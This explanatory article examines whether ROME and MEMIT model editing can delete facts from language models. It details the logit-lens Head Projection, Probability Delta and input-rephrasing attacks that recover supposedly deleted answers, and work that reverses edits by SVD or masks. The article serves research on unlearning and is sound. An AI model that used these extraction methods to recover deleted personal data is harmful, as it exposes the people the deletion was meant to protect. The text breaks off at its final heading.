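# Can sensitive information be deleted from language models by ROME-style editing?

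## What has to be deleted, and how ROME makes the edit

Model editing changes a language model's weights to alter its answer to a specific question without altering the rest of its behaviour. Researchers developed it to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known methods. ROME changes a single weight matrix and takes about two seconds per fact on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

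A method that can replace a fact might also be able to remove one. Language models learn personal details, copyrighted text and instructions for crimes from their training data, and a developer may want, or be legally required, to remove a particular item. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024) tried to delete information with ROME and its successor MEMIT, and recovered the supposedly deleted answer in up to 38% of cases in their main experiment. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what the edit does to the weights and what they counted as a deletion.

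### Why delete from the weights

When Patil and colleagues wrote their paper, developers mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach models to decline certain questions. In RLHF, people rate a model's replies, and those ratings steer further training. Adversarial prompts still elicit answers from models trained this way. A possibly deeper problem is that the knowledge may remain in the model. Patil and colleagues find it unsatisfactory for a model to be able to describe how to make a bioweapon but refrain from doing so, and they doubt that refusals would satisfy a privacy law that entitles people to have their data removed.

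The other route is to remove the sensitive text from the training data and retrain the model. Finding all of that text may be very hard, and checking whether the removal worked takes another expensive training run.

A successful edit to the weights would protect even against prompts that nobody has thought of yet. It would also protect against people who have the weights, which matters because companies publish the weights of many models. Most earlier work on unlearning (making a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain information) tried to remove the influence of particular training examples. Patil and colleagues instead try to delete a pair made up of a question, which may be harmless, and the answer that the model should no longer give. Their experiments use public facts as stand-ins for private ones. In their running example, the prompt is "The Autonomous University of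 Madrid is in" and the answer to delete is "Spain".

### Layers, hidden states and the MLP

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the open 6-billion-parameter model used in most of these experiments, has 28 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

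Each layer adds the outputs of attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) to each token's hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden states for "The Autonomous University of Madrid" are the same whatever words follow.

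An MLP contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk is the value. On this view, when the model reaches the last token of "Autonomous University of Madrid", the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve information about the university, and attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the prompt. Later experiments cast doubt on this account of where facts are stored, but ROME does not need it to be complete, and its update follows directly from treating W as a lookup table.

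### How ROME changes the matrix

ROME starts by finding the key for the subject. It runs the subject's name through the model after each of about twenty short random texts, reads off k at the name's last token in one chosen layer (layer 6 by default in GPT-J), and averages the results to get k∗. The wording around a name seems to matter little. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, compared prompt templates in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found that the vectors for a given subject stayed highly similar across them.

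ROME then uses gradient descent to search for a new value, a vector v∗ that makes the model produce the desired reply when it replaces the MLP's normal output Wk∗. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "The Autonomous University of Madrid is a", so that the model still identifies it as a university. ROME has not yet changed any weights.

Last, ROME alters W so that k∗ retrieves v∗ while other keys retrieve nearly what they did before. Suppose that W was the best least-squares fit between a large set of keys K and their values V, and write C = KKᵀ. Then WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement that the new matrix Ŵ satisfy Ŵk∗ = v∗ brings in one extra term with an unknown vector Λ:

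ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the two equations gives Ŵ = W + Λk∗ᵀC⁻¹, and the requirement Ŵk∗ = v∗ then fixes Λ. The result is

Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗) k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The added matrix is one column vector times one row vector, so the edit is called "rank-one". The true K for a trained model is unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. C summarises which directions are used heavily in ordinary text, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the update along those directions.

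### What happens to every other key

Multiply the new matrix by some other key k and the effect of the edit on the rest of the model's lookups in that layer comes out in one line:

Ŵk = Wk + s · (v∗ − Wk∗), where s = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The edit changes each key's output by v∗ − Wk∗, scaled by that key's share s. The share is 1 for k∗, so its output becomes exactly v∗, while a key with a share of 0 keeps its original output. If the university's name appears in a different sentence and produces a somewhat different key with a share of 0.6, the output moves by only 60% of the planned change. Whether that is enough to keep "Spain" out of the reply depends on how the remaining layers process the result, which the formula doesn't cover.

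Ideally, then, the share would be near 1 wherever the subject appears and near 0 everywhere else. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed it for pairs drawn from 128 subjects in eleven models. Most values lay close to 0, and more tightly so in larger models, but there were striking exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J the share between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was 1.00, so an edit there that gives the poet French as a native language gives it to Bukovsky too. (ROME's default layer in GPT-J is a later one, though the authors found overlapping keys in every layer they examined.)

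Words after the name cannot alter the key, so questions about the university's location and its founding date trigger the same change at the same place. This is why ROME needs the penalty on "is a". A prompt that doesn't mention the university before the answer does not use its key. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Someone who wants to delete the link between a name and an address therefore has to consider both directions.

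The row vector k∗ᵀC⁻¹ also lets anyone who has the weights from before and after the edit recover the direction of k∗, by subtracting one set from the other and multiplying the difference by C. Sun and colleagues used this to pick the edited subjects out of a list of candidates, with recall of about 99% for batches of MEMIT edits on Llama 3.

The official ROME code mixed the averaged key with the key for the bare name, which can make the denominator very small. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the harmful cases against 9.6 in normal ones, so the update became very large. One such edit could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from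 about 69 to about 26,000. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently identified the same inconsistency. Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, but edits for these subjects then succeeded only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL, unless the tester put random text in front of the prompt.

### MEMIT

ROME handles one fact at a time, and its authors meant it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. With the new keys as the columns of a matrix K∗ and the changes wanted for them as the columns of R, the update to a layer is

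RK∗ᵀ(C + K∗K∗ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT applies such an update to several layers in turn (layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J in the original paper, 5 to 7 in the deletion experiments), and each layer supplies roughly an equal part of the total change. After 10,000 MEMIT edits with facts from zsRE, a public set of question-answer pairs, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits.

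For a single fact, ROME and MEMIT differ in two ways. MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes as the only difference. ROME also imposes the new value as an equality, while MEMIT only includes it in the least-squares fit (*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, 2024). With one fact, MEMIT's update therefore delivers q/(1 + q) of the change intended for the layer, where q = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, which is always a little less than all of it.

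### Three editing objectives

The update leaves open what v∗ should achieve. Meng and colleagues looked for a v∗ that makes the model produce a chosen new fact. For deletion, Patil and colleagues used the same update with different objectives for v∗, starting with three that other researchers had already used.

The Empty Response objective maximizes the probability of a meaningless reply. For example, the model should continue "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" with "dummy". The authors also tried "I don't know", which looks more natural but protected the answer less well. They regard this objective as the same basic strategy as RLHF, which is to train the model to output something that does not contain the secret.

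Fact Erasure minimises the probability of the old answer, "Spain", without specifying a replacement.

Error Injection maximizes the probability of a specific false answer. Hase and colleagues use nearly the same prompt about the university, with "Sweden" as the false target. Error Injection is the standard test of editing methods, and Meng and colleagues published a dataset for it with ROME. The dataset, CounterFact, has 21,919 factual prompts, each with a false answer. Patil and colleagues include Error Injection only for comparison, because a deployed model should not answer sensitive questions with falsehoods.

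Of the three, only Fact Erasure refers to "Spain". The other two lower its probability indirectly, because the probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1. If "dummy" has probability 0.99, at most 0.01 remains for all other tokens.

### When a fact counts as deleted

For a database, deletion has a clear meaning. For a language model it does not, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge, so they define it through attack. An attacker wants the answer to a question and uses the edited model to collect B candidate answers. The number B is the attack budget. The attack succeeds if the deleted answer is anywhere among the candidates. Over N facts, with yᵢ for the deleted answer to question i and Sᵢ for the set of B candidates collected for it, the success rate against a model M is

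AttackSuccess@B(M) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(yᵢ ∈ Sᵢ)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Their main results use B = 20.

Why should an attacker get twenty tries? The authors give three situations in which a short list does the damage of a single answer:

- The attacker can check guesses, as with password attempts on someone's account.
- The attacker can act on all the candidates at once, for instance by harassing a person through every email address on the list.
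- The "attacker" is the data's owner or a regulator, who already knows the answer and is checking whether it is gone. A person who asked for a work address to be deleted would hardly be content if some method reliably turned it up in a list of twenty.

A whitebox attacker has the model's weights and can read the hidden states at every layer, while a blackbox attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

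I think this standard is sensible for phone numbers, where twenty blind guesses have almost no chance of including the right one, but it is harsher for facts with few possible answers. CounterFact has on average about 60 different answers per type of question, so a person with that list could pick 20 at random and be right a third of the time without using a model. The formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so some of the measured success on these datasets could be due to chance.

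### Edit success and damage

Wiping the whole model would reduce the attacker's success to chance, so a deletion method must also preserve the model's other knowledge. Patil and colleagues write the goal as minimising AttackSuccess@B plus λ times the damage to that knowledge, where λ sets how much damage is tolerable. They report attack success and damage separately because the right λ depends on the use.

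Two metrics measure damage as a drop in accuracy. Random Δ-Acc compares the model's accuracy after each edit with that of the unedited model on 100 other questions from the same dataset. Neighborhood Δ-Acc makes the same comparison on questions that share the deleted fact's relation and true answer, such as the country of another Spanish university. The neighbourhood test is more demanding. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours for CounterFact because the model represents them similarly to the edited subject, so an edit is more likely to affect them.

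The traditional measure of whether an edit worked is the Rewrite Score, which comes from Hase and colleagues. Let p be the probability of the target reply before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. For objectives that raise a probability (Empty Response and Error Injection) the score is

(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

and for Fact Erasure, where p and p′ refer to the old answer, it is 1 − p′/p. Either way 0 means no change and 1 means complete success; Patil and colleagues multiply by 100.

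A high Rewrite Score does not prove that an answer has been deleted. If Empty Response raises the probability of "dummy" from 0 to 0.99 and leaves "Spain" with the remaining 0.01, the score is 99 out of 100. But "Spain" is now the model's second most likely answer, and someone who samples twenty replies to the same prompt has an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99²⁰). The score also measures only the final output for one wording of the question, so it would not change if "Spain" could be read from the hidden states of a middle layer. When Patil and colleagues used ROME with Error Injection on GPT-J, the average Rewrite Score was 99.3 on CounterFact and 99.4 on zsRE, while an attack on the hidden states recovered 99.2% of the deleted answers on CounterFact and 20.7% on zsRE.

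## Testing whether the fact is gone

Patil and colleagues built three attacks to collect candidate answers from an edited model. Two read the hidden states of middle layers with a technique called the logit lens, and the third rewords the question.

### The logit lens

If h is the hidden state after some middle layer, the model's final output is

LayerNorm(h + everything the later layers add) · U

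where LayerNorm rescales the vector and U is a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product gives each token a score, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens skips the later layers:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · U

This gives the probabilities the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Training doesn't require them to make sense, but in many models they do, because each layer only adds to the vector and so tends to leave it in a form that U can decode. In early layers the most probable words are often nonsense or only loosely related, and in later layers they get closer to the final output.

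Patil and colleagues illustrate this with their running example, after an edit to delete "Spain" as the answer to "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in". At one layer, the four most probable next words are "Downtown", "Central", "Front" and "London". Some layers later, in the middle of the model, "Spain" ranks second, after "Madrid" and ahead of "Catalonia" and "Barcelona". By the last layer it has dropped out of the top four, which are "the", "a", "Madrid" and "one".

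### Three attacks

The Head Projection attack takes the k most probable tokens at each of several layers and pools them into a list of candidates. The values of k and the layers were chosen by testing different ways of dividing a budget of 20 candidates on a separate set of 100 facts. The best choice for GPT-J was the top four tokens at each of layers 17 to 21, which gives 20 candidates, or fewer if the same token appears at more than one layer. These layers come well after ROME's edit at layer 6, and the attack reads them at the last token of the prompt, where attention has by then gathered information about the subject. If "Spain" is among the top tokens there at layer 19, the edit did not stop the model from retrieving it.

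If a deleted answer enters the list of most probable tokens and then drops out, its probability must rise between some pair of neighbouring layers and fall between another. The Probability Delta attack therefore ranks tokens by how much their probability changes from one layer to the next, and collects the largest rises, the largest falls or both. On GPT-J, collecting only the rises worked best, with the top two taken at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23).

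Input Rephrasing is a blackbox attack that looks for wordings of the question where the edit fails, since an edit usually carries over to other wordings but not to all of them. A paraphrasing model rewrites the prompt, for example as "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of", and the attacker samples the edited model's replies. Four paraphrases with five samples each give the 20 candidates.

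The authors gave a paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer, then kept the paraphrases that still ended with the answer and cut off the last word. A data owner checking a deletion could do the same, but an attacker who doesn't know the answer would have to paraphrase the prompt without it. The paraphrase can also add a hint. For example, "the country of" rules out "Madrid" and "downtown", which the original prompt allowed.

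### The experiment and its results

The main experiments used GPT-J and facts from CounterFact and zsRE. A fact has to be in the model before it can be deleted, so the experiments included only questions that GPT-J already answered correctly, which were 34% of the CounterFact prompts with one-token answers and 25% of those in zsRE. GPT-J also had to give the correct token a probability of at least 0.02, which is a low threshold. That left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, which were deleted one at a time.

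The table gives the percentage of deleted answers that each attack recovered with a budget of 20, for the ordinary editing objectives.

| Model and method | Objective | Dataset | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Rewrite Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | Empty Response | CounterFact | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | Fact Erasure | CounterFact | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 99.7 |
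| GPT-J, ROME | Error Injection | CounterFact | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | Empty Response | zsRE | 36.8 | 59.1 | 13.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME | Fact Erasure | zsRE | 41.4 | 43.8 | 15.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME | Error Injection | zsRE | 20.7 | 45.1 | 10.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | Empty Response | CounterFact | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 87.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | Empty Response | zsRE | 88.6 | 88.1 | 29.3 | 91.3 |
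| Llama-2-7B, ROME | Empty Response | CounterFact | 62.1 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 74.6 |

The 38% in the abstract is the Probability Delta result in the first row. The same attack recovered 59% on zsRE, so 38% isn't the maximum even for ROME with Empty Response. The 89% comes from MEMIT with Empty Response on zsRE. In the setting of the first row, a single candidate from Probability Delta was correct 18% of the time, and raising the budget above 20 helped little.

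Patil and colleagues don't report how often these attacks find the answer in an unedited model, but one of their failed runs comes close to testing this. They also tried to delete CounterFact facts from GPT-J by constrained fine-tuning, which is ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight may move. With one objective, this had no measurable effect, as the Rewrite Score was 0.00 and accuracy on other questions did not change. Head Projection then recovered 99.3% of the answers, Probability Delta 96.9% and Input Rephrasing 75.8%.

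Compared with those figures, ROME with Empty Response reduced the success of every attack by a little over 60%. Error Injection on CounterFact reduced the success of the rephrasing attack from 76% to 20%, but the attacks on hidden states worked as well as they did without an edit. The false answer displaced the true one only in layers after those that the attacks read.

Head Projection did far worse against ROME with Error Injection on zsRE. The dataset alone can't explain this, because MEMIT with the same objective and dataset gave 90%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A result for one combination of method, objective and type of question may therefore not hold for another.

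Many of the Llama-2 edits had not worked. Even after Patil and colleagues changed ROME's settings for this model, Empty Response reached an average Rewrite Score of only 74.6. They note in the first version of their paper that ROME was less effective on Llama-2 than on GPT-J. Fact Erasure worked much better on Llama-2, with a score of 98.5. Head Projection's success rate then fell to 16% and Probability Delta's to 26%, but rephrasing, which requires no access to the weights, still succeeded 51% of the time.

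### Does MEMIT delete less than ROME?

With Empty Response on GPT-J, MEMIT left far more answers recoverable than ROME. This may be because spreading an edit over several layers leaves more traces, or because MEMIT's edits were weaker. On CounterFact, MEMIT's Rewrite Score was 87.5, so about an eighth of the probability still went to replies other than "dummy", and some of that may have gone to the old answer. MEMIT also reduced accuracy on neighbouring questions less than ROME did, by 1.0 points compared with 3.8.

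Patil and colleagues raise both explanations. In their discussion, they say MEMIT has better Rewrite Scores, but in their results its scores are lower than ROME's for all three ordinary objectives on both datasets. This makes weak edits a more likely explanation than they suggest.

Weak edits can't fully explain why more answers are recovered after MEMIT than after ROME, though. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT with Empty Response reached a Rewrite Score of 99.95, but Head Projection still recovered 87% of the answers, compared with 28% for ROME. Even here, MEMIT did less damage to neighbouring questions, so it may have changed the model less internally while producing the same output. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to do equal damage before attacking the edited models.

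### Recovered facts and lucky guesses

A model can put the right answer on a list of twenty without having stored the fact. In the running example, someone who has never heard of the Autonomous University of Madrid would guess that it is in Spain, and a language model can make the same inference from the name. Even if an edit removed everything the model had learned about this university, the attack might still succeed. Meng and colleagues observed that models guess plausible new facts after an edit, and some of these guesses will happen to be true.

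Patil and colleagues did not compare their edited models with one that had never learned the facts, so the share of lucky guesses is unknown. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* by Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), who examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They replaced the subject with "it", "he" or "she" and found that the model's original answer was still among its ten most probable tokens for 355 prompts (29%). In another 155 cases, the person's name alone suggested the answer, as a Korean-sounding name suggests Korea. They estimate that only about 478 of the 1,209 answers reflect recall of the specific fact.

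Their study used a different model and read only its final output, so 29% is not the guessing rate for Patil and colleagues' attacks. It does show that the rate could be large. Suppose that an attack always recovers facts that the model still stores and recovers the rest by luck with probability c. If its overall success rate is a, the share of facts still stored is

(a − c) / (1 − c)

If c is one third, the rate for blind picks from CounterFact's answers, ROME's 38% with Empty Response falls to about 6%. MEMIT's 73% on the same dataset falls to 59%, and the Error Injection result stays above 99%. Guessing could therefore account for much of the 38%, but not for the highest figures. The true c may well be lower, because the attacks draw on the whole vocabulary and some of their candidates are words like "the".

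Luck is also unlikely to explain the one-candidate result, since a random pick from 60 answers would be right less than 2% of the time and the observed rate was 18%. Saynova and colleagues found some prompts that give the answer away, such as those ending in "plays the sport of ice", which leave little besides "hockey", but these seem to be rare. When they scrambled the subject's name with random noise, the probability of the original answer fell by less than 40%, or rose, in only 59 of the 1,209 prompts. Later work by Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) supports the view that edited models keep the old facts. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, they reversed most ROME and MEMIT edits with a single mask over the edited weights.

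One of the stronger objectives that Patil and colleagues designed brings the Head Projection attack's success rate below 2% on CounterFact. This doesn't show that guessing matters little, because the objective flattens the middle-layer probabilities from which the attack takes its candidates, so it would remove lucky guesses along with stored facts.

### From public facts to private ones

A data owner may not care whether the model stored an address or guessed it, because a correct address on the attack's list of candidate answers exposes the person either way. No edit could reliably keep an answer like "Spain" off such a list, since anybody can infer it. But twenty random guesses at a nine-digit number have only a 1 in 50 million chance of including the right one, so if an attack recovers such a number from an edited model, the model almost certainly still stores it.

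Patil and colleagues tested public facts with one-token answers, rather than sensitive information, because it is easy to check whether a single token is on a list of candidate answers. The logit lens reads only the next token, so an attacker looking for an email address would have to apply it repeatedly, adding one token at a time, or use it to rank a set of plausible addresses. The first version of the paper suggests both approaches. Longer answers are harder to guess but also harder to extract, and the attack success rates for one-token answers don't show which effect is larger. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) later tested email addresses that GPT-J had memorised.

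All three attacks also assume that the attacker knows the university exists and wants to know where it is. A similar assumption seems fair for a person's address, because the attacker usually has a name in mind. Unlike some earlier extraction methods, these attacks do not require the original training text that preceded the secret.

Success at 20 candidates also doesn't mean that the attacker can tell which one is right. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), nearly half of the top-ranked continuations classified as memorised text were false positives, even under the best conditions. This uncertainty protects the data only if the attacker can neither check the candidates nor act on all of them.

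### What a sound test must include

The tester first needs two reference points for every attack: the unedited model and a model that never learned the fact. The unedited model shows how much the attack can recover. If it recovers only half of the answers there, a 10% recovery rate after the edit is weaker evidence of deletion than it looks. For the second reference point, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that researchers should judge unlearning against a model retrained without the data, and compare hidden states as well as outputs.

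Retraining a large model to check one deletion is rarely practical. An easier substitute is to run the same attack on prompts that replace the subject with a pronoun or an invented name of the same kind. For example, testing prompts about an invented university in Madrid would show how often the attack produces "Spain" when the model has no stored fact about the university.

The comparison should cover probabilities as well as hits. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), a model without the knowledge should in theory assign about equal probability to correct and incorrect answers, and testers can compare the distribution of the ratio between these probabilities with an expected baseline. If the question contains clues, the baseline is a better target than equal probability. A probability that is far too low can also reveal the fact. If an edit makes "Spain"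 less likely than every other country, an attacker who notices the gap can infer the answer.

For whitebox claims, the tester has to read the hidden states with a tool that works on the model in question. The logit lens does not always. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it fails to produce plausible predictions for several models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. A failed logit lens attack on such a model says nothing about deletion. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden state through a learned matrix A and offset b for that layer:

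TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's own final output. This training doesn't use the correct answers, so the lens is less likely than a probe trained on them to learn facts that the model lacks. The tester should train the lens on the unedited model, where the old answer still reaches the output, and then apply it to the edited one. Belrose and colleagues found that lenses transfer well from a base model to fine-tuned versions of it, so a lens should still work after a small edit.

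Tests of the model's outputs should include the original prompt, rewordings written without knowledge of the answer, and questions that need the fact as an intermediate step, such as which currency people use at the university. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, in most of the models tested, five unlearning methods leaked more through multi-step questions than through direct ones. A model can also score low because its replies are in the wrong format. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) attributes the low accuracy of some unlearned models on multiple-choice questions to replies that were not one of the four letters. The study therefore also measured the probabilities of the options and trained probes on the hidden states. It rescaled scores so that random choice counts as zero.

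*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger that accounts for guessing when many facts have been deleted. The tester fine-tunes the model on some of the deleted facts and measures whether accuracy rises on the others. If the facts are independent, learning some of them doesn't help the model guess the rest, so an improvement means that the model still held them. The test can't check a single ROME edit, because it needs one group of deleted facts for training and another for testing.

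## Why the fact survives an edit that looks successful

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT only suppress facts and don't erase them from the model's weights. The weights still encode a suppressed fact, but it no longer reaches the output.

The fact could plausibly survive because ROME alters only a single matrix, so that the university's key retrieves v∗ instead of the old value. If other layers also supply "Spain", or the model infers it from the word "Madrid", the update doesn't change those sources, and v∗ only has to outweigh them at the output for the edit to look successful. Models do seem to have such backups. Earlier research that Holmov and colleagues cite found that when one layer is disabled, later layers partly make up for the loss.

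### Editing a layer that may not hold the fact

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by causal tracing, a method for locating a fact in a model. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name so that the model loses the answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher runs the noisy prompt again, restores the original MLP outputs for one token in a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. On average, recovery was largest in early and middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J.

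If ROME overwrote the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knows and found no such relationship. The correlation between the tracing result and ROME's Rewrite Score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to lie in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. The choice of layer was also the better predictor when the goal was Fact Erasure.

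ROME can therefore change an answer by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. This fits the suppression hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because tracing shows which hidden states carry the answer, not necessarily which weights store it. The average Rewrite Score was also above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain.

### Reversing an edit without knowing the fact

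Anyone with the original weights can undo a ROME edit by subtracting the update, but this reveals nothing about the edited model. Reversing the edit without the original weights or the old answer is more informative, because the answer must then come from the edited weights.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, achieved this with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

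Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

ROME's update is a rank-one matrix. If it is large, it should dominate the first few terms, so dropping them should remove most of the edit and only a little of the original matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the first term was almost parallel to the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where several terms together seem to encode the edit.

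Youssef and colleagues tried this on 310 ROME edits per model, dropping up to 15 terms. With the best setting, the model predicted the same next token as before the edit in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. Without the reversal, it did so in at most 1% of cases.

These percentages don't measure how often a fact came back, because the next token isn't always the fact. One prompt was "Last Comic Standing was released on", which GPT-2 XL continued with "DVD in the US on" both before the edit and after the reversal. That counts as a success although the model never named the television network. The method was also better at removing the false answer than at restoring the original output. In GPT-J, the false answer remained in about 2% of cases, but a fifth of the outputs still differed from the originals.

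Holmov and colleagues reversed edits with a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits, aiming to make the old answer more probable than the false one while removing few weights and keeping the model's outputs close to the original. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits of other facts. For MEMIT, they trained a mask on 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000. Before masking, the old answer was more probable than the false one in at most 7% of cases. The table gives the results on the unseen edits.

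| Model | Edit | Weights set to zero in the masked layer | Old answer more probable than the false one | Same top token as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

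A mask trained on other facts is unlikely to contain the answer to a new one, so in many of these cases the edited model must still have held that answer. But the 82% should be compared with what chance would produce. If an edit had erased the fact and the mask only cancelled the false answer, the old answer would still beat an arbitrary false one about half the time, and more often if the subject's name hinted at it. Against that baseline, the mask's result on question types absent from its training is good for GPT-2 XL (77%) and weak for Llama 3.2 (59%). Recovering the original top token by chance is less likely, although that token, too, may not be the fact.

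### How an edit could suppress the old answer

To see what the edits do inside the model, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each attention and MLP layer adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edited added 4.55 to the score, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13, and the attention layers soon after it added far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the main increase came later, in the attention of layers 19 to 21. The MLPs after the edited layer behaved much as before.

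On this account, the edit writes an amplified signal into the hidden state, and later attention layers attend to it so strongly that the model doesn't output the old answer. The later MLPs still process the original knowledge. This would also explain why edited models are inconsistent. An edit that changes the capital of France to Lyon leaves related facts about Paris unchanged because it never changed the stored knowledge.

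The mask supports this account, because it removed the jumps in attention and left most of the later MLP contributions unchanged. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME could not easily work around the missing weights. Removing any tenth of a layer might hinder editing, so a random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison.

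Two other points make this explanation less certain than the reversals themselves. An attention layer can contribute more because it attends more strongly to the subject or because the vector it copies from there is larger, and measuring contributions doesn't distinguish the two. Also, the average probability of the false answer after an edit was 0.87 in GPT-2 XL but only about 0.0002 in Llama 3.2. That is far too low for an answer the model gives, so the Llama measurements may have followed the wrong token.

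### Contexts that bring the old answer back

An edited model can also return to its old answer without any change to its weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put one of three kinds of short text before the edited prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model edited with ROME, the old answer returned in 55% of cases with the summary, 62% with the repeated answer and 38% with the question. For MEMIT, the figures were 53%, 40% and 37%.

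The researchers kept only prompts that had already made an edited model revert, so these results don't estimate how often edits fail in general. All three kinds of text also name or describe the old answer, so an attacker would have to know it already, and the model might copy it from the prompt. Running the same test on facts that the model never knew would show how much of the effect is copying.

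Xie and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in later layers. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama 3 model lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36%. They found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to forget facts about certain people and topics. In that experiment, they replaced the texts about the answer with strings of tokens optimised to bring the answer back. This is closer to deletion, but the experiment covered only 50 prompts.

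Xie and colleagues' results seem to conflict in part with those of Holmov and colleagues. Both groups find that later attention layers help determine which answer the model gives. But Holmov and colleagues think the later MLPs preserve the old knowledge, while Xie and colleagues found that MLP layers made the old answer less prominent and certain attention layers made it more prominent. Both findings could be correct, because the prompts differ and attention layers can copy the answer when the context contains it.

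### Does this apply to deletion?

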